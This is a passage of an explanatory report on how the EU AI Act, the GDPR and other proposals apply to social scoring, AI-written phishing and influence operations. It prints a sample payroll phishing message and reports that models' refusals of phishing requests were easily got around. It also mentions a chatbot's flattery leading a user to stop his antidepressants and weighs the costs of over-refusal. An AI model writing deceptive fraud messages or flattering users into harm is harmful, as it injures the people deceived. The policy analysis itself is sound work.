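Providers could still make social scoring harder. Besides forbidding it in their terms, they could train a chatbot to ask what a rating is for. If the user mentions a flat, a job or a benefit, the chatbot could refuse to judge someone's reliability from social media posts and offer to compare payslips and references instead. Within the Commission's limits on monitoring, providers could also look for business customers who send thousands of personal profiles with the same scoring instruction.

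These measures would stop careless users more often than determined ones. The landlord could leave out the word "tenant" and ask only how reliable the person seems. A chatbot that refused all such requests would also refuse the nurse when she asked about her own posts.

### When is scoring high-risk instead?

Much of the scoring that Article 5(1)(c) leaves legal will be high-risk under the Act. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, as in the bank's rating of repayment records, and assessing whether they are eligible for essential public benefits, as a welfare office does.

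Prohibited social scoring can be hard to distinguish from high-risk scoring. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems describe a system that scores applicants for social housing or unemployment benefits, using demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency. The Commission calls this high-risk, provided that it is not prohibited social scoring. The welfare agency in the 2025 guidelines also predicted fraud partly from behaviour, and the Commission considered that prohibited. The difference seems to be whether the behaviour is relevant to the benefit.

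A general-purpose chatbot can move in or out of the high-risk category from one question to the next. According to the draft, a chatbot is high-risk if it is meant to give a benefits officer legal answers about a particular applicant's eligibility. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, can be exempt if the officer reviews them.

Stakeholders told the European Commission that the Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly include tenant screening, according to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The draft guidelines clarify this a little by defining creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, and by treating credit scores that determine access to housing as high-risk. A system meant to predict whether applicants will pay their rent would therefore probably be high-risk, while one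 meant to predict whether they will be noisy might not be. Either could still break the ban on social scoring, which does not depend on the high-risk list.

The classification would not change if the landlord made the final decision himself, because the European Commission looks at what the system is for. If the chatbot's provider had properly excluded such uses, the landlord might have to take on the provider's duties. DLA Piper (2026) notes that this can happen to users of tools such as ChatGPT. These duties would be a heavy burden for someone with six flats, but they would not apply before December 2027.

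### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to scoring whether or not Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits it. The Future of Privacy Forum points to the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. This resembles the AI Act's test of unrelated contexts, but it applies to the use of the data, even if nobody is treated badly as a result.

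With some exceptions, the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A landlord who automatically refuses the lowest-rated applicants may therefore be relying on an automated decision, even if he sends the rejection letters himself.

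In a later case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that people can ask for meaningful information about how an automated decision was made, including the procedures and principles behind a score. If this applied to the nurse, the landlord would have to explain her score of 3. He may not know how the chatbot arrived at that score, and an explanation the chatbot writes afterwards may not describe what produced it.

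Data protection authorities have already acted against government systems that record suspicions about people. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a Dutch tax administration system that recorded signs of possible fraud, using data from its own files, other public bodies and third parties. The Dutch data protection authority found that the administration had no legal basis for processing the data and had not defined its purpose well enough. The nurse could similarly complain that the landlord had no right to put her posts into the chatbot, without having to prove that she lost the flat because of her rating.

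## Does the Act ban phishing with a general-purpose model?

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords, money or access to a computer. The sender might pose as a bank, an employer or a delivery company. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person, for example by mentioning a recent project.

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 can cover some phishing, though the Article doesn't mention it by name. How much it covers depends partly on what the AI did and partly on what its provider could have noticed. Fraud is a crime throughout the EU, so a phisher knows that he is breaking the law, while a landlord who rates tenants with a chatbot may not.

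### How well does AI-written phishing work?

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people connected with universities. The participants had agreed to receive marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record who clicked on the link. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

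| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam about a research workshop | 12% |
| Human experts | One email offering research work, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A personal email to each participant, based on public information | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but a researcher could correct it | 56% |

In groups this small, each person counts for about 4 percentage points, so the last three results are practically the same. The gap between them and the control group is much too large to be due to chance.

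AI was far cheaper than the experts but no more persuasive. The researchers took about 34 minutes to research and write one personalized email by hand, while the automated tool did it for about four cents. The information the tool found was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

The study measured clicks, not losses, and the link only led to a survey. To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of people who clicked would become victims, a figure taken from ordinary marketing, and that each victim would lose $136. On those assumptions, 1,000 automated emails would cost about $50 to send and bring in about $1,700 from 13 victims. Real fraud could be much more or less profitable.

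The models in the study are now more than two years old. More recent evidence comes mostly from the police and AI companies, and it shows that criminals use AI but not how much difference it makes. Europol, the EU's police agency, published its yearly assessment of online crime on 28 April 2026 (Riehle 2026, *IOCTA 2026*). The assessment found that criminals increasingly use generative AI to tailor scams and automate fraud (The Brussels Times, *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*). ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* puts 2025 losses from online fraud in the EU at $64.1 billion, a total that includes fraud committed without AI.

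AI companies also find fraudsters among their own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a probable "task scam" run from Cambodia. Such scams typically offer people easy online work, then ask them to pay before they can collect their earnings.

### Does phishing violate three of the bans?

In an appendix, Heiding and colleagues claim that AI phishing conflicts with at least three of the Act's eight original bans: those on manipulation, emotion recognition and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only the ban on manipulation fits phishing in general.

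They describe phishing as subliminal manipulation because it takes advantage of mental shortcuts, but "subliminal" is the wrong label because the recipients could read every word of the emails. Phishing fits the ban's deceptive techniques much better, since it gives people false information to make them do something they would otherwise refuse to do. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use scams as examples, including a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative and one that offers fraudulent products.

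The ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. A victim who loses their savings suffers significant harm, but one who loses $136 may not. The number of victims also counts, so an authority would have a stronger case if it looked at a whole campaign.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. The researchers' tool wrote what they call "vulnerability profiles", but these contained facts such as a person's research interests and colleagues. Almost anyone can fall for an email that flatters their research. The ban can apply when fraudsters choose victims because of their age, disability or situation, as in the European Commission's example of scams that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity.

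The ban on emotion recognition does not cover phishing. It applies to AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education. Heiding and colleagues argue that phishing manipulates people in high-pressure situations, but frightening someone is different from detecting that they are afraid. Their tool collected facts from public web pages and did not infer anyone's emotions. The Act also defines emotion recognition systems as those that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

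### Does a chatbot that drafts the message "deploy" the technique?

The ban on manipulation covers an AI system that "deploys" deceptive techniques. A chatbot that talks to the victim in a false voice clearly does so. So does an automated tool that chooses what to tell each person, writes the emails and sends them. Anyone who builds and runs such a tool is both its provider and its deployer.

The ban also clearly fits systems that criminals make for each other. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, names WormGPT and FraudGPT as examples of AI used for convincing phishing. A seller who advertises a tool for fraud can't claim that the fraud was unforeseeable, though finding the seller is harder than showing that the ban applies.

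The difficult case is a fraudster who asks ChatGPT for one email, copies the text and sends it from an ordinary account. ChatGPT has not deceived the person it was talking to. OpenAI could argue that the fraudster deployed the deception and that ChatGPT only supplied the words, much as a word processor would. This argument gains support from the Commission's advice to read the bans narrowly.

Other parts of the guidelines support the opposite view. The European Commission says the ban may cover "deceptive AI-generated content" as well as conversations with a chatbot, so the victim need not have dealt with the AI directly. In discussing the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, it also mentions AI systems used to develop strategies for grooming children. Such a system helps the offender and may never communicate with the child.

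The Commission would therefore probably accept that ChatGPT deployed the technique if the victim received the email more or less as ChatGPT wrote it. If ChatGPT only corrected the spelling in the fraudster's own draft, the ban would be much harder to apply, because the draft was already deceptive. A court could still prefer the narrow reading in both cases.

### One message, four senders

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a short message from an IT department, and it produces this:

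> Hi Anna, we're updating the payroll system tonight. Please confirm your details through the link below by 5 p.m. so that your salary arrives on time. Mark, IT support

A fraudster could send the message with a link to a fake login page. A security trainer could send it to a company's staff to see who clicks, and a novelist could put it in a thriller. The real Mark could also send it, because the payroll system does need updating.

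The fraudster may be committing a prohibited practice if Anna loses enough money. The trainer is not, even though the staff don't know about the test. The European Commission says simulated phishing for security training is outside the ban because it is temporary, serves a useful purpose and causes no significant harm. The ban also doesn't cover the novelist, who deceives nobody, or Mark, who is telling the truth.

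All four could make the same request and get the same answer. The chatbot could ask what the message is for, but the fraudster can lie. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, says that "phishing emails are just regular emails". The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model usually never receives. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues more generally that the harm a model does may depend almost entirely on context that its developers cannot see.

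Phishing is an obvious harmful use of a general-purpose system, yet a provider could not tell from the payroll message whether it was helping a phisher. Critics of the Act often say that nobody can list all the harmful uses of such a system, but even a complete list would not solve this problem.

### What can refusal achieve?

A chatbot that agrees to write the payroll message may help the fraudster, but one that refuses also turns away the trainer, the novelist and Mark. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused when openly asked for phishing emails, but that these refusals were easy to get around. They concluded that stricter refusals would restrict legitimate uses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

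*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that safeguards inside the model sometimes make sense. This is true of some phishing. A message that poses as a named bank and asks for a customer's PIN has few honest uses, so refusing to write it blocks few legitimate requests. Refusal also stops people who openly say they want to defraud someone, but it does not help with messages that look ordinary.

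AI can detect phishing better when it checks incoming emails than when it is asked to write them. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that wrote their phishing emails, to judge a larger collection. It flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Its explanations often mentioned the sender's address, which a chatbot cannot check when drafting an email. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show how often such a filter would block legitimate mail, but the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the best defences are outside the model. Article 5 does little to encourage such defences, because it does not require email companies to filter out phishing.

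### What does an account reveal?

A provider can also look at everything one customer does. It can tell little from the payroll message alone, but if the same account writes as the IT department of forty unrelated companies and then drafts replies to people who want their money back, fraud is the most likely explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging single requests, partly because investigators may also have evidence from an actual attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the same approach.

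Patterns of use can also be misleading. A security training company may write hundreds of fake phishing emails for dozens of clients, so its account could look more suspicious than a cautious fraudster's. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to find out who the customer is. It also needs some history before it can see a pattern, and by then the first victims may have lost their money.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) also reports that criminals combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, and no provider sees what criminals do with a model running on their own computers.

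It is hard to measure how well account checks work. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that AI companies published too little about them. OpenAI has since published many cases of operations it caught, but readers can't tell from these how many it missed.

### Influence operations

Covert political campaigns pose a similar problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the accounts involved.

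The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The local researchers they recruited wrote much of what it published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, among other things. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

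Forged documents and invented journalists are clearly deceptive, and the European Commission says that distorting people's opinions and beliefs can count as impairing their decisions. The main obstacle to applying the ban is its requirement of significant harm. Readers who think worse of Ukraine because of a false story have not lost money or suffered damage to their health, and harm to a country's reputation is not obviously harm to a person or a group. Much of the activity also took place outside the EU, and the Act applies there only if the AI's output is used in the EU.

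The Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors about their own work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A request to tidy up a progress report looks harmless, and the report need not deceive anyone, so a model has little reason to refuse and the ban on manipulation would hardly apply to the report itself. But OpenAI learned from these reports what the operatives claimed to have achieved, including stories in news outlets and a response from a member of the European Parliament.

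An earlier case shows how refusals and account checks can work together. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and those requests gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort.

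### Nine malicious uses

The Elcano Royal Institute tested the Act against nine ways of using AI to cause harm on purpose, and found its coverage very uneven:

| Coverage | Malicious uses |
|---|---|
| Extensive | State surveillance and oppression |
| Partial or indirect | Disinformation and persuasive AI; fake and abusive content; fraud, scams and social engineering; cyberattacks |
| None, or only incidental | Biological and chemical weapons; deliberately created rogue AI; autonomous weapons; concentration of power |

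The analysis predates the 2026 amendment, so it lists AI-made sexual images as a gap. The rules for the most capable models deal with large-scale cyberattacks, but the analysis treats them as too general to cover weapons or rogue AI directly.

The institute says the Act does not explicitly regulate fraud, and mentions only transparency duties that might make impersonation less effective. Those duties would not help Anna much, because a chatbot must tell the people talking to it that it is an AI, but she receives an ordinary email from someone who used one. But the institute overlooks the ban on manipulation when it discusses fraud. The Commission's examples of scams suggest that the Act covers fraud somewhat better than the institute implies, although only when the harm is significant.

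According to the institute, many of the gaps are deliberate. Fraud and cyberattacks were crimes before AI, and legislators did not want to ban them twice. They also left out purely personal use, partly because checking it would require mass surveillance. The institute worries that this leaves malicious individuals to the criminal law, which it considers a weak deterrent now that AI has made such crimes easier and more rewarding. The gap is smaller if courts accept the Commission's view that crime is never purely personal, because a phisher would then count as a deployer.

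### What does the ban add to criminal law?

The ban adds little deterrence for phishers, who already risk prison. A gang that uses false names and operates from another country is unlikely to appear for trial or pay an AI Act fine.

The ban matters more for the provider. Criminal law would rarely hold OpenAI liable for a phishing email that a customer wrote with ChatGPT, because helping someone commit a crime usually requires knowing about it. But under the Commission's reading of Article 5, OpenAI could be fined for releasing a system that was reasonably likely to be used for harmful deception, even if it knew nothing about the particular fraud.

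An authority can also act earlier than a prosecutor usually can, because it need not wait for a victim. The European Commission presents this as a way to limit access to systems that make crime easier. It adds that the bans can cover harmful practices that are not crimes.

But the provider only has to adopt safeguards that are feasible and proportionate. For the payroll message, it may have to do very little, since nearly everyone who asks for such a message has an honest reason. An authority would have a much better case against a provider whose chatbot wrote openly fraudulent messages on request, or that kept an account open after several victims had reported it.

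## What other ways of regulating general-purpose AI have been proposed?

The ban on manipulation does little to stop ordinary-looking phishing, such as the payroll message to Anna, because phishers and honest senders ask a chatbot for such messages in the same words. Politicians, academics and AI companies have proposed at least six other ways of regulating general-purpose AI, and the payroll message is a useful test of each.

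*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes rules for models, based on what they can do, from rules for applications, based on what people use them for. EU legislators argued about this choice for much of 2022 and 2023. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI, and in March 2023 the industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, still saw no need for any. According to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023), he called ChatGPT "a specific application" that others would soon follow, and said that existing laws covered the data it used. By then the member states had agreed on a different position, and the Parliament was preparing its own.

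### Treat general-purpose systems as high-risk

France drafted the Council's May 2022 proposal to apply most of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) would have required providers to consider a system's possible high-risk uses wherever those requirements mentioned its intended purpose. The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies.

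Other providers could opt out by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, but they had to do so in good faith. The exclusion did not count if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

In December 2022, the Council of the EU adopted a position that kept this structure but gave the Commission up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adapt the requirements, with member states having the final say. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) says this avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it kicking the can down the road.

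The best argument for the Council's approach is that a provider would have to check its training data before thousands of companies built products on the model. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group, and several partners published a policy brief against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act, with more than 50 signatories. They called for rules throughout a product's life because the original developers choose the data and the design, according to Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023).

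In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued that the Council's version was unworkable because OpenAI would have to analyse the risks of every possible use of ChatGPT in every high-risk field, from grading students to summarising patients' files. Many of these were uses that nobody would ever attempt. They expected that only companies as rich as Google or Microsoft could afford this analysis. BusinessEurope, an employers' organisation, objected that such broad rules contradicted the logic of a risk-based law and would cut Europe off from some systems.

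Critics also disagreed about the opt-out. Helberger and Diakopoulos feared it would leave providers with almost no incentive to make their systems safe. Hacker and colleagues thought providers like OpenAI could hardly ever use it, because they would know that somebody was going to use their systems for something high-risk. Who was right depends on whether "good faith" is read strictly, so that nearly every provider would face the impossible analysis, or leniently, so that hardly any would have duties.

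The high-risk requirements would not have helped Anna, since phishing is not on the list of high-risk uses. But the Council's text also required providers who detected or heard about "market misuse" to take all necessary and proportionate measures to prevent more of it. The French draft had required "statistically significant trends" first, but the Council of the EU (2022) removed that condition in September. If the police had traced several payroll frauds to one ChatGPT account, OpenAI would probably have had to act. However, the duty appeared in an article on exceptions, so it might have applied only to providers that had opted out. Hacker and colleagues assumed that it applied to all providers.

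In February 2023 members of the Parliament considered a broader rule, under which generative AI would be high-risk unless a human reviewed the output and somebody was legally responsible for it. Hacker and colleagues gave the example of busy parents who send a birthday invitation written by ChatGPT without checking it. Their invitation would be high-risk, while the organiser of a hate campaign could avoid the rule by approving each message. A phisher who proofread the payroll message could try to avoid it the same way.

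### Regulate applications, and moderate what chatbots write

Hacker and colleagues wanted the high-risk duties to apply only when someone uses a model for a high-risk purpose, and mainly to the companies that adapt or use it. They compared models to screws, which must meet aerospace standards if they go into a spaceship but not if a DIY shop sells them.

A recruitment company cannot document training data it has never seen. Hacker and colleagues would therefore require developers to share the necessary information, with protection for trade secrets. The developer and its customer could divide the work by contract, but an injured person could claim full compensation from either. The developer would be liable only as far as it had influence over the product.

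Developers would have a few duties of their own, however their models were used. They would report on their models' performance and on incidents involving harmful content, and check training data for bias. They would also have to moderate what their models write, under rules adapted from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA covers services that store or transmit what users provide, so Hacker and colleagues argued that it did not cover ChatGPT, which produces the text itself.

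One proposal would let anyone report harmful output to the developer. Registered "trusted flaggers", such as campaign groups or volunteer programmers, would experiment with prompts, and their reports would get priority. The developer's engineers would then have to change the system or block the output, and check for easy ways around the fix.

The proposal does not regulate uses like the birthday invitation, and it lets flaggers report harms that legislators have not anticipated. But it puts most of the work on businesses that may be small and know little about AI, as Hacker and colleagues admit. They also make an exception for discrimination, which they think developers must deal with at its source. The AI Now Institute could argue that developers must deal with other faults in a model the same way.

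Flaggers could find prompts that make a chatbot write openly fraudulent messages, such as one in which a bank asks for a PIN. They could do much less about the payroll message, because blocking it would also block the real Mark. Anna couldn't report it usefully either. A flagger's report contains the prompt and the output, but she has only the email and doesn't know whether a chatbot wrote it.

Hacker and colleagues also wanted professional users to disclose AI-generated content that they publish. They accepted that malicious users would ignore this duty, but thought authorities could then at least fine them for failing to disclose. The duty would not apply to phishing emails, because they are private, and the DSA's stricter rules for platforms do not cover private messages either.

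### Create a separate category and keep monitoring it

Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a "general-risk" category with duties written for general-purpose AI. For example, the draft AI Act's rules on training data mainly covered accuracy, completeness and bias. Helberger and Diakopoulos also wanted the law to consider whether companies had taken the data without getting permission from its creators or paying them, an issue they call "extraction fairness".

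Helberger and Diakopoulos's main proposal draws on a different part of the DSA, which requires very large platforms to regularly assess and reduce the risks that their services create for fundamental rights and society. Providers of very large generative models would have a similar duty. Because providers would have to keep looking for new risks, legislators would not have to guess the dangers in advance and list them in an annex that is hard to change.

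They also wanted regulators to check contract terms. When a product has no fixed purpose, the terms largely determine who may do what and who is responsible. A provider can use them to shift liability onto customers who know less and have little power to negotiate.

Regular monitoring needs much less foresight than the Council's approach. The weakness of monitoring is that providers assess their own products, using a concept that is hard to measure. Kutterer points out that no common method existed for identifying systemic risks, and that the largest platforms' first assessments were not due until the end of August 2023.

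Monitoring would work fairly well against phishing, since patterns across accounts can reveal fraud that a single payroll message does not. But the duty to monitor would apply only to the largest providers, so phishers could switch to a smaller one or run a model on their own computers. Fairer contract terms would not stop phishers, because they ignore the terms.

### Rely on codes of conduct

In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a stricter position than the Council's. It would have required providers of all foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts. Providers of generative models would also have had to design them so that they did not produce illegal content.

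That November, France, Germany and Italy called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to the Reuters report *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer Technology, 2023). Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits, and a new body could check how they did so. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first, and that governments would introduce them only after systematic breaches and a study of what had gone wrong.

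The three governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, not from the technology itself. They also had economic reasons. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that if Europe wanted to play "in the top AI league", it had to regulate only the applications. European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had also lobbied against strict rules for models.

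A better argument for codes is that companies and officials can update them quickly. Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, warns that legislators may have to keep amending a law that is too closely tied to one technology. But he also notes that scholars have repeatedly found company self-regulation inadequate for AI. "Mandatory" codes barely bind companies if they carry no penalties. An official of the Parliament told Euractiv that the paper proposing the codes was "a declaration of war".

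Self-regulation already addresses phishing to some extent. OpenAI bans accounts that it links to scams, and a code of conduct could add to this, for instance by having companies warn each other about fraudsters who move between providers. But a provider might tolerate phishers because they pay for subscriptions, and under the November proposal it would at first have faced no penalty for doing so.

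### What the final Act took from these proposals

The dispute put the whole law at risk. Gstrein and colleagues call general-purpose AI one of the most controversial subjects. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of "marathon" talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). According to Kutterer, the deal combined much of the Parliament's substance with the Council's structure, and borrowed from the EU's laws on digital platforms.

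Each of the four proposals left something in the final text:

- High-risk duties still depend on a system's purpose, as Hacker and colleagues wanted, and providers can still avoid them by properly excluding high-risk uses, as the Council had proposed. The Act did not adopt the system of flaggers.
- General-purpose models have their own category, and providers of the most capable ones must keep assessing systemic risks. This is close to what Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed, but the Act has no general check on whether contract terms are fair.
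- The codes survived as a way for companies to show that they meet binding duties, and no longer replace those duties.

The Parliament proposed requiring that generative models be designed not to produce illegal content, but the negotiators dropped the requirement. This proposal was the most directly relevant to phishing, although the payroll message contains nothing illegal until a fraudster adds the link.

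### Let people sue for the harm

Under civil liability, people harmed by a chatbot can claim compensation, which gives companies a reason to prevent harm without anyone having to decide in advance what a chatbot may do. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI "czar", prefers product liability to a system in which governments approve AI. Constantin points out that the EU has already chosen strict liability, under rules that start on 9 December 2026.

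Those rules are in the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

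The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. The man who stopped his antidepressants after weeks of flattery from a chatbot might therefore have a claim for his hospital stay. Anna would have no claim if a phisher emptied her bank account, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. Even if the phishing link had destroyed her family photos, she would have to persuade a court that being able to write an ordinary email makes a chatbot defective.

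The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped Anna more. It covered fault-based claims for any loss that national law compensates. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Anna would still have had to show that OpenAI was at fault. Hacker and colleagues worried that this directive, together with the Council's high-risk duties, would expose providers to large claims for breaking rules they could hardly follow.

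Work on the proposal had stopped by January 2024, according to Kutterer. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. People who lose money to phishing therefore depend on national law, which usually gives them no such help in proving their case.

Liability works best for a serious injury with a chat log as evidence, and poorly for many small losses. If a gang uses an AI system to take €100 each from 10,000 people, the damage is €1 million, but few victims would pay a lawyer to recover €100, and most would not know which system the gang had used.

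### Control the largest developers

Several American states have passed laws aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits, which no other state had required, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

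Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants federal law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and letting the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes even stricter control, under which companies could release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that they are safe.

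The case for acting before release is that no court can undo a catastrophe or properly compensate its victims. Governments are also slow, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He has also said that the fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

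The charge of capture is hard to settle. Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic too, but an established company can afford them more easily than a new competitor. In October, Sacks objected more specifically to an earlier draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same threshold the AI Act uses to presume systemic risk. Sacks argued that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

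He is probably right that a fixed figure will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. It can also miss dangerous models because, as Kutterer noted in 2024, small models trained on better data can outperform larger ones. A revenue threshold like New York's exempts start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

None of these measures would help Anna much. Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Theft by deception can qualify if an AI commits it without meaningful human oversight, but only on that scale. Testers could measure how well a new model deceives people, but a 90-day delay would not stop older models from writing the payroll message.

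### The options compared

| Option | Whom it binds | When it acts | Must harmful uses be known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk by default, with an opt-out | Providers of general-purpose systems | Before release, and after reports of misuse | Yes, for every high-risk use |
| Rules for applications, with content moderation | Mainly companies that adapt or use a model; developers for reporting, bias and moderation | When a high-risk use begins, and after each report | Yes for high-risk uses, no for reported output |
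| Separate category with monitoring | Providers of very large models | Regularly, for as long as the model is in use | No, but providers must recognise new harms |
| Codes of conduct | Developers, at first without penalties | Whenever the code says | Depends on the code |
| Civil liability | Makers of defective products, or companies at fault | After someone suffers damage | No |
| US state laws | The largest developers | Before release, and after incidents | Only broad kinds of catastrophe |
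| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers | During training and before the next model | Only broad kinds of catastrophe |

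## What do the Act's rules for the models themselves add, and who enforces them?

The American laws cover only the largest AI developers, whereas the AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some duties and providers of the most capable models more. These duties apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model, so they might prevent some harm that the bans in Article 5 could only punish afterwards.

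### Two levels of duty

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request.
2. Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the rule that lets creators reserve their work from automated copying.
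4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Only the duty to inform other companies helps much with the bans. A start-up that builds a companion app on a GPT model might learn from OpenAI's documentation that the model agrees with users too readily, and then test its app for flattery. But the Act does not specifically require the documentation to cover manipulative behaviour, so the start-up may have to discover it itself.

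Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on against attack.

The duty to report incidents covers smaller harms than the name "systemic risk" suggests. The Act defines an incident as serious if it leads, even indirectly, to one person's death or to serious harm to one person's health. Companies that follow the Code of Practice have 10 days to report a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. If ChatGPT had flattered the man who stopped taking his antidepressants, OpenAI might have to report his hospital stay once it learned of ChatGPT's part in it. The AI Office could use several similar reports to find a pattern that no single user can see, though a report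 would not establish a breach of the ban on manipulation.

### When does a model pose a systemic risk?

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

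Regulators cannot easily measure any of this before release, so Article 51 adds a numerical test. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The count includes later stages of training as well as the first. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without interruption, would reach the threshold in about twelve days.

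A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as the model's test results and how many businesses use it.

### Does the threshold still work?

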